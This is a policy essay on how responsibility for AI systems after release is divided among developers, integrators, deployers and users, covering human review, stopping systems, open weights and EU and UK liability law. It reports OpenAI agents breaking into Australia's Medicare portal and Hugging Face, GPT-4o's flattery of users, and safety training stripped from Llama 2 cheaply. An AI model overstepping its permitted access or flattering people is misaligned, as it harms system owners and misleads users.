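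The ministries have postponed a fuller treatment of systems where several agents work together. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Actually Changed in Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Business Operator Guidelines*, finds this frustrating because companies are starting to have real trouble with chains of agents that act on each other's output. He still thinks the delay was right, since an official definition written too early would be harder to undo.

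Approval rules might not have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. They would have helped only if a program had detected that a search for public statistics had become an intrusion, and then paused the agent. A network restriction would have been more reliable. IMDA prefers this kind of limit, which blocks an action, to instructing the agent not to take it. But an agent confined to a short list of websites is much less useful for research.

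### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Policies that require human review assume that the reviewer will notice when the system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. He also objected that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame to the front-line workers who sign off.

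The second objection matters even if reviewers catch some errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lender would run the assistant unsupervised only if its error rate were below 1 percent, but accepts 3 percent because officers will check its work. If the officers catch 30 percent of the errors, the remaining error rate is 2.1 percent, and applicants are worse off than they would have been under the stricter standard with no reviewer.

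Recent experiments mostly support Green on deference. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 percent on average and the others 85 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial was small, and no hospital would keep a system that was wrong half the time, but the doctors were trained and working in their own field.

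Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, they tended to favour it too, following severely biased recommendations up to about 90 percent of the time. The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters, and their jobs did not depend on their choices. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on human review as the safeguard against discrimination.

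In early 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School reported three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved accuracy, but bad advice still lowered it.

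Oversight can also weaken when disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions, and found that those required to correct any suggestion they rejected accepted more wrong ones. A lender that makes officers write a paragraph whenever they overrule the assistant, but lets them agree with one click, therefore discourages the scrutiny it hired them to provide. IMDA's suggestion of a written justification for high-risk actions avoids this problem because it applies to approvals as well as rejections.

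### When review does help

These experiments don't show that review is useless. Most of them measure what happens when the advice is bad, and a lender also has to count the cases where an officer and a good assistant do better together.

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is the best recent example of a carefully designed combination of people and AI outperforming people alone. It assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI scored each scan first. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, show that screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that using AI cut the radiologists'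 reading work by 44 percent. The trial did not compare the AI with and without radiologists, so it does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This makes sense because a reviewer who is worse than the system can't easily tell which of its answers to reject. A loan officer is unlikely to beat an AI assistant at adding up payments, but she may know that freelance translators get paid in lump sums, or be able to phone the applicant.

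Human review is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't and has time to use it. A loan officer with 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which isn't enough to read six months of bank statements. Reviewers also do better when they form a view before seeing the system's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance more than showing them an explanation did, though people liked those designs least. Lenders could reserve this slower procedure for large loans and proposed refusals.

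IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. Both are useful warning signs but weak measures of oversight. If the assistant gets 60 of 2,000 recommendations wrong, a 3 percent override rate could mean that the officers caught all 60 mistakes, or that they overturned 60 correct recommendations and missed every mistake.

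Planted errors are more informative. If managers add 50 wrong recommendations to the queue and officers catch 15, the estimated catch rate is about 30 percent, and the true rate is probably between 19 and 44 percent. The managers must remove the planted cases before any letter goes out. Green similarly proposes requiring governments to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A developer could reasonably do the same before telling customers that "a human makes the final decision".

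### Degrees of stopping

If reviewers miss too many mistakes, somebody has to stop all or part of the system. Firms often delay this because they assume it means shutting everything down.

| Step | In the lending case | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit use | Stop using the assistant for self-employed applicants | The fault affects a group or setting the firm can identify | Other affected people may go unnoticed |
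| Disable a feature | Let it summarise statements but not recommend decisions | One function causes the harm | Staff may recreate the function by asking in another way |
| Suspend | Turn the assistant off until engineers find the cause | Nobody yet knows how far the fault reaches | Applications pile up |
| Withdraw for good | End the product and help lenders move | Repair has failed, or the risk outweighs the benefit | Lenders lose the product and whatever they built around it |

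IMDA recommends matching the response to the alert in much the same way. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, serious ones should pause the agent until someone has looked, and a catastrophic malfunction may call for termination and a fallback. It also recommends giving every agent its own identity in a central register. Without one, a company could lose track of an agent and be unable to switch it off.

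The developer should decide beforehand which evidence triggers which step and who can order it. Some legislators would give regulators that power as well.

### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through most of these steps in sixteen months. In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its driverless taxis collided with a fire engine there. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

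On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

At 7.7 miles per hour a car covers 20 feet in under two seconds, so a remote operator had little chance of reviewing the decision to pull over. Pulling over was itself a safety routine, meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Making sure a car can be "decommissioned safely", in the OECD's words, is therefore an engineering problem, because stopping immediately can block an ambulance and pulling over can drag someone underneath.

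More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video, relying on it to show the dragging, but connection problems interrupted it, and nobody told the regulators that the car had moved again. The DMV said it first learned of the dragging from another agency. It obtained the complete video on 13 October.

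On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise paused driverless operations in every city. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after this kind of crash. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

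Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the update, a similar crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles in total. Given those figures, grounding the whole fleet looks excessive, and disabling the pull-over routine after collisions might have been enough. Cruise could have done that on 3 October, but its cars ran for more than three weeks with a fault the company knew about.

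But a regulator can accept a small stop only if it believes the company's account of the fault. Once the DMV thought Cruise had misled it about the crash, it had little reason to rely on Cruise's word that everything else was safe. Cruise would probably have lost much less by describing the crash frankly on the first day, even if that had led to a short suspension.

### A service that hospitals depend on

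Cruise's passengers could take another taxi. Hospitals often can't replace a system at short notice, and switching it off may hurt patients.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Tully and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption in internet traffic from 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34 percent). The failed services included some that staff use directly for patient care. The update was to ordinary software rather than AI, and the study did not measure harm to patients. But a developer that suddenly cut off a widely used medical AI system could cause a similar kind of disruption.

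A hypothetical system ranks brain scans by urgency for 300 hospitals, which together handle 3,000 urgent scans a day. Its developer discovers that it sends one urgent scan in 200 to the bottom of the queue, so 15 patients a day may wait for hours. If the developer turns the system off, radiologists will read scans in order of arrival, and all 3,000 patients might wait 20 minutes longer, which can matter for a patient with a bleed in the brain. It isn't obvious which option is worse, and the developer doesn't know how many radiologists each hospital has on duty.

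Limiting the system is probably the better response. The developer could set a maximum wait, so that a radiologist reads every scan within half an hour, whatever its score. It should tell the hospitals at once, give each of them a switch to turn the system off, and agree on a date for shutting it down if the repair fails. An immediate central halt makes sense when a fault makes the system worse than having none, as when software sets lethal drug doses.

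All this assumes that hospitals can manage without the system. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to perform critical tasks manually as agents take them over, and recommends enough training and practice to maintain core skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that skills do fade at four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. A hospital can check whether it can manage without the system by working without it for a few planned hours every few months, with extra staff present.

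### Weights that others have downloaded

A developer that has published a model's weights can no more halt the copies that others have downloaded than it can correct them.

In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images. Removing the official version made the model slightly harder to find, but other people's copies remained in circulation, and computers that already had the model were unaffected.

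Developers can't rely on safeguards inside the model, because anyone who holds the weights can train those safeguards away. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

If the software firm runs the lending assistant on a downloaded model, the developer can't switch the assistant off, but the firm and any cloud company that hosts it can. The developer can publish a warning, though it may not know who needs it. A register where business users can sign up for safety notices would cost very little. Running a downloaded copy also has an advantage for hospitals, since the developer can't suddenly shut it off.

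None of this stops someone who downloaded the model to misuse it, so the developer has to deal with the worst risks before release. MIC and METI only ask businesses to consider "any potential social impacts" when they release systems as open source. A more concrete approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of such text. However, the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

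A developer could also offer a new model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. During that time it can still suspend the model if monitoring finds a problem its tests missed.

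## Dividing responsibility among developers, integrators, deployers and users

Suppose the freelancer loses her biggest contract because, without the loan, she couldn't buy the equipment for it. She wants to know who should have prevented this. The loan officer followed the recommendation. The lender bought the assistant as advertised, the software firm could not retrain the model, and the developer had never heard of her. If we accept each of these true statements as an excuse, nobody has to answer for the refusal.

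### Many hands and long chains

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to find one who did enough, or knew enough, to deserve the blame. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers and executives had all played a part. She listed three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

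Patients injured by the Therac-25 could at least sue its manufacturer. But *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI products increasingly come from chains of separate companies, each of which keeps running and changing its own part after the sale. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The lender knows the software firm and probably the developer, but it may never have heard of the company whose program converts bank statements into text. If that program starts dropping minus signs, the lender will see strange recommendations and look for the cause in the wrong place.

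A model's standing instructions are a good example. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but cannot see the others'. The developer might tell the model to be cautious about financial matters, the software firm might tell it to recommend refusal when in doubt, and the lender might tell it to ignore deposits it can't identify. Each instruction is defensible, but together they could lead to many freelancers being refused, and no company could find out why by reading only its own instructions.

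Outsiders can't see the whole chain either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large model developers, so a forty-person software firm and its lenders would probably not appear on it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using a system may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know that it has created one, or may supply a part that is harmless until somebody combines it with another. A duty to disclose addresses only the first. For the other two, somebody has to test and monitor the whole product.

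### Blame for the nearest human

When a failure is hard to trace, people tend to blame whoever last operated the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had misclassified her. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time but was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided against charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had found that she was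 streaming a television show on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

Technical standards can have the same effect. Elish discusses the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after the pilots mishandled a sudden return to manual control. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The standards don't cover failures in the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so if the autopilot meets its specification, only the pilot can have failed. A lender can do something similar by writing in its policy that the loan officer "makes the final decision", which makes every wrongful refusal the officer's mistake by definition.

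Elish writes more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't establish how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, where the press blamed the software rather than the technicians. She thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A lender therefore has good reason to establish the cause of a wrongful refusal before it disciplines anyone.

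### The argument from control

The main argument for giving the developer duties after release has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms appear only when people use a system.
2. Only the developer can change the model, and only the developer can see how it behaves across all its customers.
3. A duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost.
4. The developer therefore owes duties that continue after release.

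The first premise is hard to dispute. Hospitals discovered the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model while using it, and GPT-4o's flattery became obvious only after OpenAI released the model. Arithmetic strongly supports the second premise, because a single lender will almost never see a rare harm.

The third premise is that the law should put the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", as the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose 2,000 lenders use products built on a model that misreads irregular income. Having staff check for the mistake would cost each lender £1,500 a year, or £3 million a year altogether. If the developer can correct the model for £1 million, the developer should do it. But if the mistake occurs at only one lender, because that lender scans its bank statements badly, the duty should be the lender's, since a £500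 scanner would fix the problem.

Duties can also be divided on grounds other than cost. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who has the expertise and resources to act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* has a similar list. Teichmann argues that the principles work together and help with unclear cases. They often do, but they can also conflict. For example, a university that publishes a model for free controlled its training, but gains little from its use and may have no staff to maintain it. Someone then has to decide which principle matters most.

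### Objections to the argument

Deployers know things that the developer can't know. A hospital can validate a diagnostic tool on its own patients, as Teichmann notes, and the lender knows that it has just advertised to freelancers. The developer therefore shouldn't be responsible for everything, and the conclusion above doesn't claim that it should. The lowest-cost test also has to be applied to each harm separately, because the developer can correct how the model reads a bank statement at the lowest cost, while the lender is better placed to correct a minimum income that is too high.

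If a bank's contract bars the developer from keeping any of its data, the developer can see only part of what happens when the bank uses the model. But developers write the standard terms for most of their customers, so they choose some of these limits themselves. They could at least ask for counts of known errors. A large bank that refuses even that has taken over the job of looking for faults in the model, and it should have to report any it finds to the developer.

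Open weights are a more serious problem for the second premise, because publishing them ends the developer's control over the copies. Teichmann explains the EU AI Act's lighter treatment of open models on these grounds. But a developer shouldn't be able to escape every duty by choosing to give up control. It can still owe warnings and corrected versions, while a software firm that runs a downloaded copy takes over the other duties.

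Another objection is that deployers will grow careless if the developer has to pay for everything. This is a good reason not to make the developer the only party liable, but it has little force against giving each party its own duties. As an invented example, suppose misread incomes cause £100,000 of harm a year. The developer can halve the harm for £20,000, and the lender can then halve what remains by spending £5,000 on checks. If both act, the harm falls to £25,000 and the precautions cost £25,000, for a total of £50,000. If the developer must compensate everyone whatever the lender does, the lender saves £5,000 by skipping its checks, and the total rises to £70,000. The lender will do the checks if it has to pay for the £25,000 of harm they would have prevented.

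Small developers may be unable to pay for years of monitoring. Teichmann suggests that a small company adapting an open model could document the model's limits, test it for the narrower use, and leave improving the underlying model to its original developer. That seems reasonable if the original developer is still maintaining the model. Duties could also depend on how many people a model affects, since a small company's model may have millions of downloads. But some costs can't be waived. If a two-person company can't afford to find out whether its model wrongly refuses people credit, it shouldn't sell the model for credit decisions, at least until a larger partner or an insurer takes on the risk.

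The third premise also has the same weakness as Learned Hand's comparison, because the developer itself estimates what a correction would cost. With these qualifications, the argument succeeds for models that developers run on their own servers. It supports giving those developers a continuing share of the work, and giving developers that publish their weights a smaller share.

### Four versions of the lending case

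In the first version, the software firm retrains the model on ten years of the lender's files. Those files record the decisions of officers who distrusted freelancers, and the assistant learns the same bias. The software firm has to correct the fault because it chose the files and could have tested the result. But part of the fault may come from the original model. Suppose the original misreads 10 percent of freelancers' incomes and the retrained model misreads 16 percent of the same files. The software firm is responsible for the extra six points, and the developer still has to deal with the original ten. This comparison requires the original version, which is one more reason to keep it available.

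In the second version, the software firm warns the lender in March that the assistant leaves out large irregular payments, and asks the lender to have staff check them. The lender does nothing. It is now mainly responsible for the refusals that follow, because it knew about the fault and had an easy way to catch it. This depends on the warning being specific enough to act on, since "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't tell the lender what to check. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That case concerned a company's responsibility for published statements, a different area of law, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. If the software firm could have fixed the fault in an afternoon, it should have done so rather than warn 60 lenders and leave them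 to work around it.

In the third version, the developer replaces the model in March without telling anyone, and refusals of self-employed applicants double. Cobbe and colleagues point out that developers update their models regularly and that customers may be unable to see the changes or reassess the result. The developer is responsible because only it knew there was anything to test. But if it had offered a version that stayed the same and the software firm had chosen automatic updates to save work, the firm would share the responsibility. The lender also becomes responsible once its own monitoring should have caught the change.

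In the last version, the user lies by ticking a box to confirm that she has checked a loan applicant's invoices, and the assistant approves a loan that the applicant can't repay. The lender normally answers for what its employees do at work, and it can discipline her. The developer shouldn't have to detect the lie, because the model had no access to the invoices. But before the lender blames the loan officer, it should look at how her work is organised. If she has to tick the box to open the next file and her manager expects 400 files a day, the lender has made the lie almost compulsory. If the same thing happens at many lenders, the software firm also has some responsibility, because it could easily require officers to upload the invoices.

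An applicant who forges a bank statement also deceives the assistant, though she isn't its user. Lenders and their suppliers have to expect forgery, so it doesn't excuse a lack of checks.

The table below shows how these cases support dividing the duties when the developer runs the model on its own servers. No country's law divides them in exactly this way. This division gives the developer more work after release than Japan's guidelines do.

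| Duty | Developer | Integrator (software firm) | Deployer (lender) | User (loan officer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the model's limits, test results and changes | Show how the assistant reached a particular output | Give the applicant reasons she can contest | Record her own reasons |
| Monitor | Look for rare harms and patterns across customers | Test the whole product and watch it after each update | Check results for its own applicants, group by group | Flag outputs that look wrong |
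| Handle feedback and complaints | Answer fault reports from integrators | Pass model faults to the developer and fixes to lenders | Reply to applicants and correct decisions | Pass complaints on |
| Report incidents | Tell regulators and all affected customers about faults in the model | Tell regulators, lenders and the developer about faults in the product | Tell regulators, affected people and the software firm | Tell the lender at once |
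| Correct and update | Retrain or roll back the model, with notice | Change instructions and filters, then retest | Apply fixes and reopen past refusals | Follow the revised procedure |
| Oversee and stop | Suspend a model version | Suspend the assistant or one feature | Give reviewers time and authority; stop local use | Override a wrong recommendation |

### Contracts

Companies in the supply chain already divide these duties by contract. Contracts can specify details that a statute would leave vague, such as 30 days' notice of a new model version, access to the old one for a year, and a telephone number for incidents. The EU AI Act relies on contracts too. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that companies supplying parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing how they will share information with the system's provider and help it.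 Suppliers of open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model.

The stronger party usually writes the contract. The developer tends to be stronger because it depends very little on any one customer, while a customer's whole product may depend on the developer. Cobbe and colleagues describe service terms in which AI suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw a product at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. This resembles what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, but a supplier that runs the model on its own servers also keeps control of it after the sale.

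Suppose the software firm pays the developer £40,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the model leads lenders to claim £600,000 from the software firm, the firm can recover at most £40,000 from the developer and may go bankrupt. English courts can strike out unreasonable limits in a company's standard terms, but usually not in contracts governed by foreign law. Contracts organise work within the chain well but do little to protect people outside it, such as the freelancer, who has no contract with the software firm or the developer.

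### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability gives injured people a claim that doesn't depend on a contract. They have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this system to software, including AI. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. Some countries will miss that deadline, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* reports that Austria has not completed the work.

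Under the directive's preamble, a software developer, including an AI provider, should count as a manufacturer (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A person harmed by a finished product can also claim against the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of the underlying model. Neither the product manufacturer nor the component maker can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

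The new directive's most important change for systems in use is to narrow the defence that a defect probably arose after the manufacturer sold the product. Under Article 11, a manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided this was within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, either directly or through another company. A manufacturer can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but IBF Solutions points out that the relevant time now includes the period when the product remained under its control. If a developer was still sending out updates two years after release, it can't rely on what it could have known on the day of release.

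In the hypothetical system that ranks brain scans by urgency, an update three months after installation sends some urgent scans to the bottom of the queue, and a patient suffers brain damage while waiting. The manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the original version worked. It would have a much better defence if it had issued a repair and the hospital had failed to install it, since installation was outside its control. The directive makes a manufacturer pay when the absence of a safety update hurts someone. If the manufacturer expects claims, this has a similar effect to an order to supply updates, which the directive doesn't directly impose.

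The directive also bases liability on control when someone else changes the product. EUbusiness summarises the rule for upgrades as saying that whoever modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control should be liable. In a medical version of the retraining case, the software firm would be treated as the manufacturer if its changes were substantial. The directive protects some small suppliers by letting a small software company agree with the larger manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer won't recover compensation costs from it, and the injured person still gets paid.

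None of this would help the freelancer, even if she lived in Vienna. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination on their own, so a wrongly refused loan falls outside it. Businesses can't claim under it. The directive comes close to the argument from control, but only for certain kinds of harm to individuals.

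### One answerable entity for a self-driving car

Britain, by contrast, makes a single organisation responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls this organisation the authorised self-driving entity, and the government can't authorise a vehicle to drive itself without one. It might be the carmaker or the company that wrote the software. The entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts, including after the vehicle is sold.

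The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and she must take over if the car issues a proper request and gives her enough time. This is almost the reverse of Elish's crumple zone. The company can't argue that she should have been watching the road, because it obtained its authorisation by showing that she didn't need to.

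A 2018 Act deals with compensation separately. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether the carmaker, the software company or a sensor supplier caused the crash. If the owner neglected a safety-critical update, the insurer may be able to refuse to cover the owner's own injuries, but it still has to pay the pedestrian.

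The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it remains largely untested. Driving is also a single task with a familiar standard, which few AI products have. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers, but nobody has an equivalent standard for everything a language model might do. Making the developer answer for every loan decision, diagnosis and legal letter produced with its model would also ignore what its customers know and control.

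A narrower version could work for particular uses. A financial regulator could require each credit assistant to have one named company, probably the software firm, that answers for how the assistant performs and can demand help from the developer. The freelancer or her lender would then know whom to ask. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment had a similar advantage, because it placed the duty on the firm that held the information. But the named company might be the one with forty employees and no power over the model. It would need insurance and a legal right to the developer's cooperation, since it is unlikely to get either through negotiation.

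### Gaps for general-purpose models and agents

In the EU, no single entity is answerable for general-purpose AI, and developers' duties after release depend heavily on how large their model is. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, have to monitor them and report serious incidents. Meyers and colleagues found no comparable duties after release for smaller general-purpose models. The Act also doesn't require developers of these smaller models and the companies that build on them to tell each other about serious incidents.

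If the lender's assistant ran on one of these smaller models, the software firm might have to report a serious incident to an authority once the high-risk rules apply, but it wouldn't have to tell the developer. Meyers and colleagues recommend general principles for cooperation after release, with everyone in the chain sharing what the others need. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, and both might prefer general principles to detailed duties. But this reporting gap is clear from the Act itself, and closing it would give such companies more work.

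Agents fit the EU's categories even less well. Meyers and colleagues observe that an agent works across changing tasks, so it is neither a high-risk system with one intended purpose nor simply a model, and much of the risk depends on how the deployer sets it up. The law also depends on someone having made a choice that can be examined. If an agent breaks into a server to fulfil an innocent request, neither the user nor the developer asked for the break-in. A victim suing for negligence would have to use records held by the developer to prove that the developer should have foreseen and prevented it.

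The Product Liability Directive wouldn't have helped the organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in 2026, even if those organisations had been in the EU. They were companies and public bodies, which can't claim under the directive. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was experimental.

Two recent *Just Security* articles argue that general liability law has similar gaps. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps that particularly concern model developers. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed treating the development of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with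 dynamite, so that a developer would pay for resulting harm even if it had been careful. Victims would then not have to argue about whether the harm was foreseeable. Developers would also pay for some harms that their customers could have prevented more cheaply, unless courts reduced the award when a customer had been careless.

The EU had been considering a more modest reform, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, which would have helped people who sued for negligence. If a company had broken a rule of the AI Act meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. DLA Piper attributes the withdrawal mainly to differences between national legal systems, and reports that no replacement is under consideration.

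The agent incidents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, names Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. They worry that it does not fully protect the public or European businesses when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

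Virkkunen's argument about prevention has some merit, because the Commission has already used the Act to ask several developers about their safety practices. But fines go to public funds, so a company whose server an agent has damaged would still have to sue for compensation under national law and prove both fault and causation. The withdrawn directive would have made at least causation easier to prove.

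## What makes the duties bind

A company can sue someone if an AI agent damages its server, but nobody can sue a developer just for ignoring Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*. A developer may still follow them because a customer insists, because it fears bad publicity, or because it expects them to become law. These pressures influence some companies but have little effect on others.

### Five sources of force

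| Source | What it can compel | From whom | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Nothing directly, though it can make a fix cheaper than an argument | Companies whose customers, staff or investors care | Faults that nobody outside can see |
| Purchasing conditions | Whatever the contract contains, such as logs, notice of changes and audit rights | Suppliers that want the sale | Small buyers, and harms the buyer doesn't feel |
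| Existing consumer and data law | Honest claims, lawful use of personal data, records | Firms that deal with consumers or handle personal data | Faults that involve neither |
| Power to ask questions and publish answers | An answer, or a public refusal to give one | Any company willing to respond | Companies that don't mind the publicity |
| New statutory duties | Specific acts by a specific date, with penalties | Companies the statute defines | Events below its thresholds |

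xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, shows how weak reputation can be. On 6 January 2026 it announced that investors had put in $20 billion. Newspapers around the world were reporting that week that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs.

A buyer can demand things that no law requires, such as a year's access to old versions of a model. The freelancer's lender is too small to get that from the developer, but a government buying for a whole health service might get it. But buyers protect their own interests. A lender that wrongly refuses a good applicant loses the profit on one loan and will probably never find out, so it has little reason to negotiate hard on applicants' behalf.

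Consumer and data protection law already apply to much of the supply chain, and the penalties can be large. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a firm up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. On company law, Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* cites *ASIC v Bekier*, in which Australia's Federal Court accepted that AI can help directors meet their legal duties, but only if they control its use appropriately. None of these laws specifically requires a developer to monitor its model. A regulator first has to find a familiar wrong, such as a false statement or a misuse of personal data.

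Some bodies can do little except ask questions in public. On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The chair of the science committee also wrote to the AI minister, asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She gave the minister two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish the answer.

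A parliamentary committee's invitation to give evidence depends on the person feeling obliged to attend. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg declined repeated invitations to give evidence to a Commons committee about Facebook, and the committee could do little about it.

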